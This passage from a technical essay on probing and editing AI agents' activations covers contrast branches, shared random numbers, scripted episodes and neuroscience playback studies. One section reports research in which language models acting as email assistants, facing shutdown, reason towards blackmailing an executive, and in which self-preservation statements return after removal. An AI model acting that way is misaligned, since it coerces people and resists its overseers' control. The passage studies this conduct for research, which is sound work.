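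Dropping tied pairs narrows the population further, to choices that seemed to affect the reward. These may be a minority, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a model's mathematical reasoning barely changed its chance of solving the problem. The WebShop analysis also leaves out searches, because nobody can list every query an agent might type. An analyst should report how many states each filter removes and, where possible, how confident the agent was at the remaining states.

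### From decodable to unused

The readout is trained on rewards that the analyst collected, and it may compute part of the action values itself. Its success would therefore not show that the network had computed those values, even if the labels for every state were perfect.

The door gives a simple case. Suppose one activation, b, is the probability that the door is locked. At an open door, let trying the key first succeed 60% of the time and pushing first 90%, again with invented figures. The advantage of the key over pushing is then

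(0.55 − 0.45) × b + (0.60 − 0.90) × (1 − b) = 0.40 × b − 0.30.

A linear probe can learn the weights 0.40 and −0.30 from the labels and pick the better action every time, even though the network has only encoded the lock. If the robot pushes when b is 0.8, it chooses a worse action than the probe does, but it has not ignored a value, because its network never computed one. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) gives a general form of this argument. Under a fixed policy, the probability of a future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the possible hidden states, so if a network encodes the hidden state linearly, the event is linearly decodable too.

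In WebShop, a readout could combine separate encodings of price and product features in the same way. The Grid result is harder to explain this way, because the length of a path around obstacles is not a weighted sum of the cells on the map. However, the Grid baseline was a fixed formula. A fairer baseline for Grid would be a probe trained on the raw map with the same labels, and a fairer one for WebShop would be a classifier trained on the text of the pages.

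Another test is to fit the readout on a different model's activations. He and Jiralerspong found that the activations of Qwen2.5 while it read a prompt predicted the average answer activations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activations did. Qwen2.5 did not generate the answers, so the prediction must have relied on information that several models extract from the same prompt. If the 7-billion-parameter model's activations predicted the 32-billion-parameter model's action values as well as the larger model's own activations did, the readout would be weak evidence that the larger model had computed a value for its own decision.

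Luo and colleagues changed the activations as well as decoding them. Adding the direction that the readout uses had little consistent effect on the agents' preferences. They then fitted a linear map, which they call Natural Value Transport, from differences in value to the accompanying differences in activations. The differences came from pairs of prompts that marked one cell as blocked or free in Grid, and from two products on the same page in WebShop. Edits built from this map shifted preferences towards the action the readout favoured, most consistently in later layers. Neither random directions of the same size nor shuffled versions of the map reproduced this pattern.

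The shuffled control is weaker in WebShop than in Grid. In Grid, the researchers shuffled the pairing of value differences with activation differences and refitted the map, so the control still came from real changes in activations. In WebShop, they fitted the map normally and then scrambled the order of the numbers in the result. The scrambled edit may not resemble the difference between any two real products, so this control is close to another random direction. It doesn't rule out that any ordinary difference between products would have shifted the choice.

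Steering the agents throughout their episodes improved the average outcome for every model. Grid success, measured on 100 maps, rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen. Average WebShop rewards, counting only episodes with at least one choice between several products, rose from 0.473 to 0.501, from 0.417 to 0.458 and from 0.358 to 0.452, in the same model order.

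The gains show that the edits affect what the agents do and that the readout contains useful information about what to do. But the readout learned from path lengths or rewards that the analyst supplied, so the gains don't show that the network already encoded this information as a value. A robot that encoded only b would also do better if someone used the probe's formula to steer it towards the key.

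*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses more cautious wording for a similar probe on a policy's own episodes. In that paper, "recovers the state" means only that a linear probe can decode the state from the policy's features. The paper separately tests whether editing the activations along the decoded direction changes the action as the task's rules predict, compared with a random edit of the same size. In similarly cautious wording, the WebShop result is that, on pages where the agent's choice varied between samples, a linear readout trained on continuation rewards ranked products better than the agent's greedy choice did.

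## Changing one thing at a branch and comparing activations

Contrast branches restart from one parent state with one change, so they can show what the agent's activations respond to, whereas continuation branches all start from the same activations and can't show this. If the robot reaches the door in two branches that differ only in the light's signal, any difference in its activations beyond rounding comes from the light. Free episodes almost never supply such a pair. Chandra and colleagues argue for building snapshots into Interphyre, their physics simulator, on the grounds that running a simulation forwards cannot hold the past fixed while one variable changes partway through.

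### The procedure

1. Choose the change and write down everything it should leave alone.
2. Restore the parent state twice, once for the changed branch and once for the unchanged branch.
3. Make the change in the world or in the observation, and let the network process that observation in the normal way.
4. Record the activations in both branches at the first step after the change, before the agent acts.
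5. Compare the difference with the noise floor.
6. Repeat from many parent states, making the change in both directions.

The change should look like something the environment produces, or the network may respond to its odd appearance. *MemHarness* (2026) tested whether an agent checks a stored memory against its current situation. It used a language model to make small factual edits to 2,000 observations from ALFWorld and WebShop, and required each edit to keep the structure of the original. In one example, the original observation said a drawer was empty, and the agent followed its memory and searched elsewhere. After the edit, the agent rejected the memory and picked up the mug it had been looking for. If the edited observations had used a different layout, the agent could have rejected the memory because of the layout alone.

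The unchanged branch should pass through the same editing software, with the original value written over itself. Otherwise, a stray line break added by the software would appear only in the changed branch. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar control for changes to an agent's action. It restores a failed run at one step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. For comparison, it repeats this with the agent's original action and fresh random samples, because a failed run may succeed the second time by luck.

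### When to change the lock

The robot sees the light before it chooses a side, so changing the door and its light can also change the side the robot arrives on. Suppose the analyst saves the parent state just before the robot sees the light, then runs one branch with a locked door and one with an open door, each with the matching light. The robot goes left 95% of the time when the door is locked and 5% of the time when it is open. If the branches use independent random numbers, the robot arrives on the same side in both branches in only 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs. In the other 90.5%, a difference in activations at the door could come from the arrival side.

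Keeping only the same-side pairs is not a good solution. In each of them, the robot broke its habit in one branch, perhaps because it misread the light and stored the same answer in both.

The analyst could instead wait until the robot is at the door. By then the light is out of sight, so the analyst would have to add a new observation, such as a panel on the door that repeats the light's signal. But if the light read "locked", a panel reading "open" contradicts it, and the activations may differ because of that contradiction.

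A better option is to feed the robot's saved observations through the network again, changing only the light, and repeat the recorded actions instead of letting the robot choose. Both branches then reach the door on the same side at the same step.

| Where the analyst makes the change | What differs at the door | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot sees the light | The light's signal and usually the arrival side | The two effects are mixed |
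| In the saved history, with the walk fixed | The light's signal | The robot rarely produces some of the histories |
| On a panel at the door | The newest observation | It contradicts what the robot saw earlier |

The first two rows measure different effects. Branching before an event measures its total effect, which here includes its effect on the arrival side. Editing what the agent has seen, with the world held fixed, measures what Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a controlled direct effect. They warn that an edited history may no longer match the world. If the robot dropped its key on the way and the analyst deletes the drop from its history, the history will show the robot still holding a key that is lying on the floor. The analyst can instead change the history and the world together, or branch before the drop.

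### Separating the lock from surprise

Editing the history can make a later action surprising. A robot that saw "open" goes left only 5% of the time, so the edited history "open, then left" contains an action the robot would seldom have taken. The usual measure of surprise for an event with probability p is −ln p, in nats. Going left has a surprise of 3.0 nats after "open" and 0.05 nats after "locked".

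Language models appear to track how surprising the latest token was. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a fixed text and added one token, ranging from the model's likeliest continuation to much less likely ones. The more the token's surprise exceeded the average expected from the model's prediction, the more uncertain the next prediction became. They also found activations that varied with the latest token's surprise. Shifting the activations towards the high-surprise pattern made the next prediction more uncertain, so the model uses this information.

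In another test, Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the assistant's side of a conversation with text from a different model. The activation directions that represented surprise and uncertainty became almost unrelated to those for the model's own text. An inserted sentence could therefore change the activations considerably, regardless of what it says about the lock. They used simple prompts and did not test agents, whose contexts always mix their own text with pages and tool outputs.

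One control for surprise is a change that is equally unexpected but irrelevant to the lock. Suppose the panel contradicts the light in 2% of episodes, and the panel's frame, normally silver, is red in another 2%. Each event has a surprise of 3.9 nats. The table gives made-up changes in a probe's score, which is higher for "locked".

| Light seen earlier | Change at the door | Change in the probe's score |
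|---|---|---|
| Locked | Panel changes from "locked" to "open" | −4.0 |
| Locked | Frame changes from silver to red | −1.5 |
| Open | Panel changes from "open" to "locked" | +1.0 |

The red frame lowers the score by 1.5, though it gives no information about the lock. If surprise has the same effect when the panel contradicts the light, the lock accounts for the other 2.5 points of the fall.

Reversing the change gives a second estimate, because the effect of the lock should change sign when "open" becomes "locked" and the effect of surprise should not. The effect of the lock is half the difference between the two panel results, (1.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 2.5, and the effect of surprise is their average, (1.0 − 4.0) / 2 = −1.5. The two methods agree here because the invented effects are additive. In a real network the effects might not be, and a disagreement between the methods would show that.

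The same calculation works for edited histories. The analyst changes the light from "locked" to "open" in episodes where the robot went left, and from "open" to "locked" in episodes where it went right, because each edit creates a rare combination of light and direction.

For a language-model agent, the analyst can measure how unexpected an observation is by adding up −ln p over its tokens, using the model's own probabilities. Unusual spelling and formatting also raise this sum, so it is safer to use several irrelevant changes than just one.

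Neuroscientists have long had to separate surprise from a change of belief. *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs* describes a task in which people judged whether shapes or tones currently predicted winning money. The cues were right only 90% of the time, so an unexpected loss did not always mean that the rule had changed. According to *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, two studies with such controls found that activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region, reflected belief updating, but a third found that it reflected surprise.

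### Why the first step is the safest comparison

At the first step after a change, the histories of the two branches differ only in that change. Once the agent acts, the branches can differ in the action, the page it leads to and everything that follows. A web-agent study by Aghzal and colleagues shows that this can happen quickly.

They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites, with at most ten interactions per task. At each step, they gave the agent a list of available actions in the prompt and told it to choose one. They counted an action as hallucinated if it was not on the list, such as trying to type into a search box that the page did not have. Their data contain 2,071 actions from 300 episodes, and 32.6% of the actions were hallucinated.

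When the valid action that the agent had chosen was deleted, the agent hallucinated in only 38% of cases and found another valid action in the rest. The original and changed runs were then followed for three more steps.

| Steps after the deletion | Pairs choosing the same action | Word overlap between the pages | Change in hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 | −8.5 points |
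| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 | −6.7 points |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 | +12.1 points |

Word overlap, the number of distinct words that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either, was 1 at the moment of the deletion. One step later, the agents chose the same action in only 28.1% of pairs. The deletion led to fewer hallucinations after one step but more after three. A difference in activations at these later steps could come from the page, the previous action or the deletion itself.

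Some of this divergence came from the test itself, because deleting the chosen action forces the agent to do something else, which usually separates the runs immediately. A change that leaves the original action available might delay this. The researchers also compared the changed runs only with the originals, so the figures don't separate the effect of the deletion from the variation between two ordinary runs on a live website.

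Even at the first step, deleting a line shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. Replacing the line with another of the same length avoids this. For longer edits, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend a similar control, a placebo history with the same number of tokens and turns but inert content.

A change can also fail because the agent has the same information from another source. When Aghzal and colleagues added random noise to the network's representation of the action list, the agent's choice changed only if the list was its sole source for the page element it had picked. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used that element, and it recovered the element's name from the record of its own actions. If the robot had written the light's signal in its map file, the analyst would have to change both the file and the light.

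A linear probe predicted the hallucinations before the agent wrote anything, using activations at the last token of the prompt. It reached an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out episodes. An analyst would use the same position for a first-step comparison, but the probe was also sensitive to the prompt's formatting. Its performance fell substantially when the researchers changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list.

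They found a similar loss when they steered the agent with a probe from a slightly later position, where the agent starts to refer to a page element. Moving the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85.4% of hallucinations with the original format and 58.1% with the new one. In both formats, it turned 7.0% of valid actions into hallucinations. The correction rates are consistent with 35 of 41 cases and 18 of 31, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

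The new prompt changed both the list's format and the format in which the agent was told to write its answer. Contrast branches could separate the effects of these two changes. From one saved page, the analyst could change only the list's format in one branch and only the answer instructions in another, then measure how much each change moves the probe's score.

### Changing the agent's own words

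A language-model agent's history includes reasoning the model wrote, and an analyst may want to change that too. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the source of the replacement text matters. In its main scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. A second scenario concerns whistleblowing.

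For the blackmail scenario, they collected 20 chains of reasoning from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. They cut each chain before every sentence and sampled 100 continuations from each cut to estimate how much each sentence changed the outcome. They then inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, at the five most influential positions in each chain.

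The inserted sentences came from four sources. Some were handwritten, some came from another model's reasoning, and some came from the same model's reasoning in a different run. The researchers obtained the rest by resampling, which meant having the model continue its reasoning from the chosen position many times and keeping the sentences that expressed the intended meaning. They call resampled insertions on-policy because the model could plausibly have written those sentences at that point.

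Inserted sentences from the first three sources mostly had near-zero effects on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, reducing the rates by up to 100% for some intended meanings. The researchers also classified what happened in the text right around each insertion.

| What followed the sentence | Handwritten | Another model | Same model, different run | Resampled at that point |
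|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan shifted | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: plan shifted | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

Resampling has a clear advantage in the "no effect" rows but a much smaller one for plan shifts in the blackmail scenario, where a shift followed 67.4% of resampled sentences and 62.0% to 64.7% of the others. The large difference in final outcomes therefore can't come only from how often the plan shifts nearby.

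Sentences from the same model but a different run did no better than handwritten ones. This suggests that how well a sentence fits the preceding reasoning matters more than which model wrote it. An earlier experiment also suggested this. Replaying a scripted conversation about consciousness shifted a probe's readings much as holding the conversation with the model did.

Macar and colleagues describe their measures as black-box, meaning they observed what the models wrote and did but not their activations. A sentence that doesn't affect the outcome could still change the activations greatly. But their result is a reason not to treat a weak response to a handwritten sentence as evidence that the network lacks an encoding. The agent never writes observations, so the corresponding standard for an observation is whether the environment could have produced it at that point.

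They also found that models often returned to a removed idea. To measure this, they removed the idea each time it reappeared and counted the removals needed to keep it out. Statements of self-preservation took about one to four removals. An analyst who deletes a thought and records activations several sentences later may therefore be studying text in which the thought has come back.

### What a random draw shows

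Resampling at one point also avoids a problem with comparing finished transcripts, which is that earlier reasoning influences both the sentence and the outcome. Macar and colleagues give an example from a separate experiment, in which a model decided whether to interview job candidates. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanied a negative decision 99% of the time, but it had very little effect on the decision because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

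Branches that start from the same prefix share the same earlier reasoning, so only the random draw determines which sentence comes next. If later draws are independent of that draw, it can affect the rest of the run only through the text it selects. Systematic differences between branches that continue with different sentences are therefore effects of those sentences. This includes differences in activations, since the network computes them from the text.

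The draw does not show which property of the sentence had the effect. In this invented example, a language-model version of the robot writes one sentence at the door before acting. The analyst samples 100 sentences from the same prefix and gets the results below.

| | Mentions pushing | Does not mention pushing | Expected share that push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses doubt about the lock | 32 | 8 | 74% |
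| Expresses no doubt | 6 | 54 | 18% |

The robot pushes 90% of the time after mentioning pushing and 10% of the time otherwise, whether or not it expressed doubt. Doubt has no effect, but sentences that express it are followed by a push 56 percentage points more often than other sentences because they mention pushing more often.

*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the effect of one attribute of a text as its average effect over all possible variations of the rest. Estimating this effect requires describing the rest of the text well enough to account for its influence. Here that would mean recording whether each sentence mentions pushing, along with its length, tone and anything else that could matter. The same difficulty arose with an observation in the web-agent study. Adding noise to the action list changed the agent's choices more than adding it to the task description,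 but this didn't show which property of the list was responsible.

An experimenter can change some properties of a text without changing its words. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical text as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Since the words were the same, the attributed source must account for the difference.

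The argument from a random draw doesn't apply if the analyst chooses the text by its outcome. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they picked a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved increasingly long parts of it into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the parts got longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence.

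The researchers conclude that the hint biases the reasoning gradually. The text clearly pushes the model towards the hinted answer. However, the researchers selected chains that ended in that answer, and such chains might have the same effect even if the model had never seen a hint. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful comparison.

### Sharing random numbers after the change

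An analyst who has to compare later steps can at least remove differences caused by randomness unrelated to the change. Restoring the random-number generator's state gives both branches the same sequence of numbers, but if one branch uses more numbers than the other, matching steps may no longer get the same ones.

Suppose the simulator's next random numbers are 0.62, 0.08 and 0.91, and the robot's key jams if the number drawn for it is below 0.10. In the unchanged branch, the simulator uses the first two numbers to decide whether the wheels slip at steps 18 and 19. It then draws 0.91 for the key at step 20, and the key doesn't jam. In the changed branch, the robot stands still at step 18, so the simulator skips one draw. It then draws 0.08 for the key at step 20, and the key jams. The jam looks like an effect of the change.

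*Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) avoids this by assigning random numbers to absolute time steps. Whatever happens at step 18, the draw at step 20 uses the number stored for step 20. If several events can happen in one step, each also needs its own number. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in disease simulations. Aligning the random numbers reduced the number of simulations needed for a given precision, more than tenfold in some applications.

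For a language model, Ma and colleagues store random numbers for each token position. One method of using them divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a segment for each possible token, as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the stored number. Another, the Gumbel method, adds a stored random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Ma and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent. Both give every token the right probability, but they can pair the branches' tokens differently.

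For example, suppose the unchanged branch gives "wait" a probability of 20% and "key" and "push" 40% each, while the changed branch gives "wait" 40% and the others 30% each. With a stored point of 0.65 and the tokens in that order, the first method picks "push" in the unchanged branch and "key" in the changed one, even though "key" and "push" are equally likely within each branch. The Gumbel method cannot make that switch, because the scores for "key" and "push" fall by the same amount. It can still switch from "push" to "wait", but only because "wait" has become more likely, so it is the better choice for contrast branches.

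With shared noise, an analyst can also check for unintended changes. Ma and colleagues use the simulator to work out which parts of a scene the change could have affected, and count any difference elsewhere as an error. For example, if changing the light moved a box in a sealed room, the analyst would know something had gone wrong. *Twin Rollouts* is a short note about models that generate video, and its only illustration is a small grid world. Even with shared random numbers, two histories diverge once the agent has made different choices, so the first step remains the best place to compare activations.

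### Testing the observation before editing the activations

Contrast branches show that activations respond to a change. To test whether the agent uses the encoding, the analyst has to edit the activations directly, as in the steering experiments on action values. If the edit has no effect, it may be faulty, or the network may never have been able to respond correctly to the change.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, begin by ruling out the second explanation. They studied a recurrent network with 192 activations that predicts how two moving objects will travel and collide. They wanted to change an object's velocity by editing the network's activations once, then see whether its predictions followed the new path for 12 steps.

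Before trying a small edit, they ran three tests:

1. Continue from the original state and check that the predictions are right.
2. Show the network an observation with the changed velocity, let it update its activations normally, and check its predictions again.
3. Return to the original activations, add the full difference between the changed and original activations, and check that the result matches the second test.

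The second test shows whether the network can handle the change, and the third shows whether the editing method works. On three newly trained networks, at least 92.2% of cases met all the criteria in every version of the first two tests, above the 80% the researchers required. The third test's results matched the second's within numerical tolerance in all 1,536 cases. The researchers had trained these networks on examples with changed velocities, so other networks might do worse.

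They tried smaller edits only after that, restricting them to a few directions in the activations. During development, four directions were the fewest that met their criteria. They then fixed the method and tested it on three new networks. Two passed in full, the number they had required in advance.

The analyst would first change the light in the saved history and check whether the robot switches from using its key to pushing. A robot that encodes the light but chooses by arrival side alone would not switch, so editing that encoding shouldn't change its action either. If the robot does switch, the analyst can add the full difference in activations to the unchanged branch, then try adding only the part that the lock probe reads.

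The edit also needs its own controls. Liu and Chen compared their edits with random edits of the same size, edits meant for the other object, and edits meant for a different time. Their velocity edits passed, but their edits to an object's position failed the required comparisons. For the robot, suitable controls would be a random edit of the same size and the difference in activations produced by the red frame.

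## Pairing the agent's own episodes with scripted ones

Contrast branches are most reliable at the first step after a change, because the two runs soon diverge. To get whole episodes in which chosen variables vary independently, an analyst can script them and record them alongside episodes in which the agent acts freely. The script can set what the agent sees, what it does or what its environment looks like.

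| Pairing | What the analyst prescribes | At the door | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | Every observation | The network receives the recorded view from an earlier walk, and its choices have no effect | Does being in control change the activations? |
| Prescribed actions | Some or all of the actions | A coin toss decides which side the robot takes | Does an encoding survive when the agent's habits no longer tie variables together? |
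| Hand-built layouts | The environment | The robot walks down a corridor with two doors | Does an encoding from ordinary episodes work where the layout gives a clear test? |

### Tossing a coin for the arrival side

The analyst runs 1,000 episodes, locks the door in half of them and lets the robot see the light as usual. At the partition, a coin toss decides whether the robot goes left or right. The robot chooses all its other moves. Tossing a coin in each episode gives roughly 250 states for each combination of lock and side, while shuffling 1,000 prepared assignments gives exactly 250. Since the robot walks the whole way, its memory of the light has the usual time to fade.

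The coin toss also solves a problem that more free episodes could not. Suppose the robot misreads the light 5% of the time and always acts on its reading. In free episodes it goes left exactly when it reads "locked", so its reading and its arrival side agree in all 1,000 states. The expected accuracies, again invented, are below.

| What the probe detects | 1,000 free states | 50 free exceptions | 1,000 coin-toss states | 500 coin-toss states that break the habit |
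|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival side | 95% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| The robot's reading of the light | 95% | 0% | 95% | 95% |

In the free episodes, every robot that breaks the habit has misread the light. In the coin-toss episodes, most of the robots that break it have read the light correctly and gone the other way only because of the coin.

Random assignment makes the side independent of everything that happened before the toss, including things nobody logged. Random assignment doesn't balance what the robot does afterwards, so a probe that detects only the raised gripper from the earlier example would still score 90%. The analyst could toss a second coin for the gripper, which would give 125 states for each of the eight combinations. In the free log, weighting those eight combinations equally left an effective sample size of only about 68.

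Some robots may not follow the script. Suppose the robot remembers the light in 80% of episodes, and in half of those it turns back if the coin sends it the wrong way. Of the 500 episodes that break the habit, the robot remembers in 400 and never reaches the door in 200 of those. That leaves 300 arrivals, and the robot remembers in 200 of them. A probe that is always right when the robot remembers and guesses otherwise would score 83% on the arrivals, compared with 90% if all 500 had arrived. The analyst should therefore report how many episodes left the script and on which side, or block the way back.

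### Playback experiments in mice and people

Neuroscientists have compared controlled and replayed experience in this way since at least 2012. Widmer, O'Toole and colleagues used a typical version in *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* (2022). In the closed-loop condition, a mouse runs on a spherical treadmill, and its running moves a virtual corridor past it. At random times the view freezes for one second. In the open-loop condition, the mouse watches a playback of the view it produced earlier. It can still run, but running no longer moves the corridor.

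Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener reported in 2012 that some neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex responded strongly when the view froze during running. Playing the same freeze to a stationary mouse produced smaller responses. They interpreted the neurons as signalling a mismatch between the visual movement the mouse expected from its running and what it saw. Widmer and colleagues cite a finding that fits this account. Mice raised without any link between movement and vision lacked these responses until they first experienced the link.

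Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, tested whether the link was necessary. They showed mice a striped pattern that drifted at a constant speed, whatever the mice did, and stopped it for one second in a random quarter of trials. Of 1,019 recorded units (mostly single neurons), 60% responded reliably to the stops, with 345 becoming more active and 270 less active. The responses were larger when the mice were running.

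A mismatch signal should be strongest for stripes moving from front to back, since that is how the world moves past a running mouse. Muzzu and Saleem tested eight directions and found no such preference. Units that became more active when the stripes stopped mostly preferred stationary patterns anyway. Running also strengthens visual responses.

A hypothetical neuron shows how these two properties could produce what looks like a mismatch signal. When the mouse is still, the neuron fires 4 times a second for a moving pattern and 10 times for a stationary one. Running doubles both rates, so when the pattern stops, firing rises by 6 spikes a second if the mouse is still and by 12 if it is running. This neuron would meet the 2012 criterion, which required a response at least twice as strong during running, even though its firing doesn't depend on a comparison between running and vision. In Muzzu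 and Saleem's data, 13% of units met the criterion, within the 5% to 39% that earlier studies had reported.

Keller and three colleagues published a reply, objecting mainly that Muzzu and Saleem had not recorded closed-loop responses in the same animals and so couldn't show that one kind of response explained the other. Keller's group reanalysed recordings from mice raised in the dark, whose only visual experience was in the virtual corridor. In mice that had controlled the corridor, a freeze produced a larger response in the closed loop than during playback, even when the mice were running in both.

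Muzzu and Saleem (2023), in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, accepted this as convincing evidence of a mismatch response in the population. But in mice raised with an uncoupled corridor, the responses in those two conditions were similar. The old comparison, between closed-loop running and playback to a stationary mouse, would have shown a mismatch signal in these mice too. In that comparison, the mouse both loses control and stops running. Muzzu and Saleem argue for comparing closed-loop running with playback during running, and note that nobody had yet done so for individual neurons or for normally raised mice.

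A human version of the experiment has the same problem. In *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2025) had people walk through a virtual corridor that froze for half a second every 10 to 15 seconds, then sit and watch a playback. The freezes produced much smaller brain responses during playback, but the participants had both lost control and stopped walking. The researchers argue that walking didn't simply amplify every visual response, because the jump in the view when movement resumed produced similar responses in both sessions.

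Playback also came second, so participants might have got used to the freezes. A reviewer of an earlier version, *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses in occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, suggested playing back someone else's recording and varying the order. The revised paper includes a separate group who watched the previous participant's recording before walking. The closed-loop responses were still larger.

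The stricter comparison has not become standard. For example, *A Functional Influence Based Circuit Motif* (Vasilevskaya and Keller, 2026) labels the 15% of neurons that respond most strongly to closed-loop freezes as prediction-error neurons. This rule could also select neurons like the hypothetical one above.

### Why exact playback adds nothing for a network

A mouse's brain receives signals about its own movement that are missing from the picture on the screen. A network has no such separate source. If it uses no internal randomness, its activations at step t are

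gₜ = f(x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where each x is an observation and each a is an earlier action that the network receives as input. Starting from the same memory and feeding in the same sequence gives the same gₜ, apart from rounding. The formula has no term for who chose the actions. If an exact playback gives different activations, the analyst has found a fault in the set-up, as with an unchanged branch.

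Playback is informative only when it changes an input to the network. Suppose the robot's network receives its own latest choice along with each new view. The analyst plays a recording of a walk down the left side but feeds in the choices the network makes during the playback. If the network chooses to go right and the next view shows the left side, its inputs conflict, and its activations can differ from those in the original episode. This corresponds to a mouse running during a playback. If the network never receives its own choices, the playback gives exactly the original activations.

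The counterpart of a frozen corridor is a step where the agent's action has no effect and the observation repeats. Researchers who study Sokoban agents call these thinking steps. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes. The network updates its memory three times per step, and the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra updates. The activations changed because the history now contained five repeated observations. Feeding the network a recording of those same observations would have produced the same result.

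A scripted history therefore differs from a free one in whether the agent would have produced it. A network can in principle detect this difference, because at each step it computes which actions are likely, and it may later receive an action to which it assigned a low probability.

Language models seem to do something like this. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the directions for surprise and uncertainty changed almost completely when another model's text replaced the model's own. But the replayed conversations about consciousness shifted a factuality probe much as a live conversation did, so not every encoding depends on who wrote the text.

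Neither result shows that a model encodes authorship itself. A model's own text is usually less surprising to it and has a recognisable style, and a probe for authorship could be detecting either of these instead. An analyst could control for surprise by choosing some of the model's less likely samples and the other author's most predictable passages, so that the two sets match. A classifier trained on the text alone would show how well style identifies the author.

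### Measuring how unlikely a script is

The policy's own probabilities give a measure of how odd a script is. The total surprise of its actions, in nats, is

S = −Σ ln π(aₜ | hₜ),

where the sum runs over all the steps and π is the policy. A large S means the agent would rarely have chosen those actions in that situation.

Free episodes also have a positive S, because an agent that samples its actions sometimes takes unlikely ones. A scripted episode's S should therefore be compared with the usual range for free episodes. Suppose a robot takes 20 steps, and at each step it makes one move 90% of the time and another 10%.

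| Actions over 20 steps | Total surprise |
|---|---|
| Free episodes, on average | 6.5 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.9 |
| Script with the likely move every time | 2.1 nats |
| Script with the unlikely move at half the steps | 24.1 nats |

The first script is unremarkable because 12% of the robot's own episodes (0.9²⁰) consist of exactly those moves. The second is about six standard deviations above the average.

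One very odd action can be hard to detect from the total for a long episode. Over 200 steps, the same robot's free episodes have an average total of 65 nats, with a standard deviation of 9.3. An action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds about 9.2 nats, which is only about one standard deviation. The analyst should therefore report the most surprising action as well as the total.

The coin-toss script adds surprise only at the turn, where going left after the light read "open" contributes 3.0 nats. The robot chooses its other moves itself. Prescribing all 20 moves could add much more surprise, which is a good reason to script as few actions as the question requires. Scripting the gripper also adds surprise, because it makes the robot do another thing it would normally avoid.

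The probabilities should come from the network's output in that episode. A robot that has misread the light may be nearly certain to go left, even though robots in general go left only 5% of the time when the door is open. If an agent always takes its most probable action, any other action has a probability of zero, which makes S infinite. The analyst can then count the forced choices, or use the probabilities the network computes before it selects an action.

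For a language model, the sum includes the tokens of every thought or action the script attributes to it. Longer texts have higher totals, so the script's total should be compared with those of the model's own samples of similar length from the same point. The earlier experiments with inserted sentences suggest that a sentence the model would not have written there may have little effect on what it does.

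S covers only the agent's choices. The robot might never see a corridor with two doors in practice, but once there it could behave ordinarily and have a low S. How odd a layout is depends on how the environment generates layouts, which the policy's probabilities don't measure.

The same probabilities let the analyst recover ordinary proportions from scripted episodes. Suppose the robot's output always gives the habitual side 95%. The coin gave each side 50%, so an episode that follows the habit gets a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 and one that breaks it gets 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. The effective sample size for ordinary behaviour is then

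1,000² / (500 × 1.9² + 500 × 0.1²) = 552.

Weighting 1,000 free episodes to balance the four combinations gave only 190. If only one set of recordings can be made, it might therefore be better to use the coin toss, provided that forcing the turn doesn't change how the network encodes the lock. Testing that requires the robot's own episodes.

### Hand-built levels in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the agent's own episodes, on ordinary generated levels. They then edited the agent's activations on levels they had built by hand, to test whether the agent used what they had found with the probes.

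Each designed level offered a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by either route. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes stood next to targets and the agent could push the fourth along either route. At each step, the researchers added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added a direction of movement at the start of the long route, until the agent had taken it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

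| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
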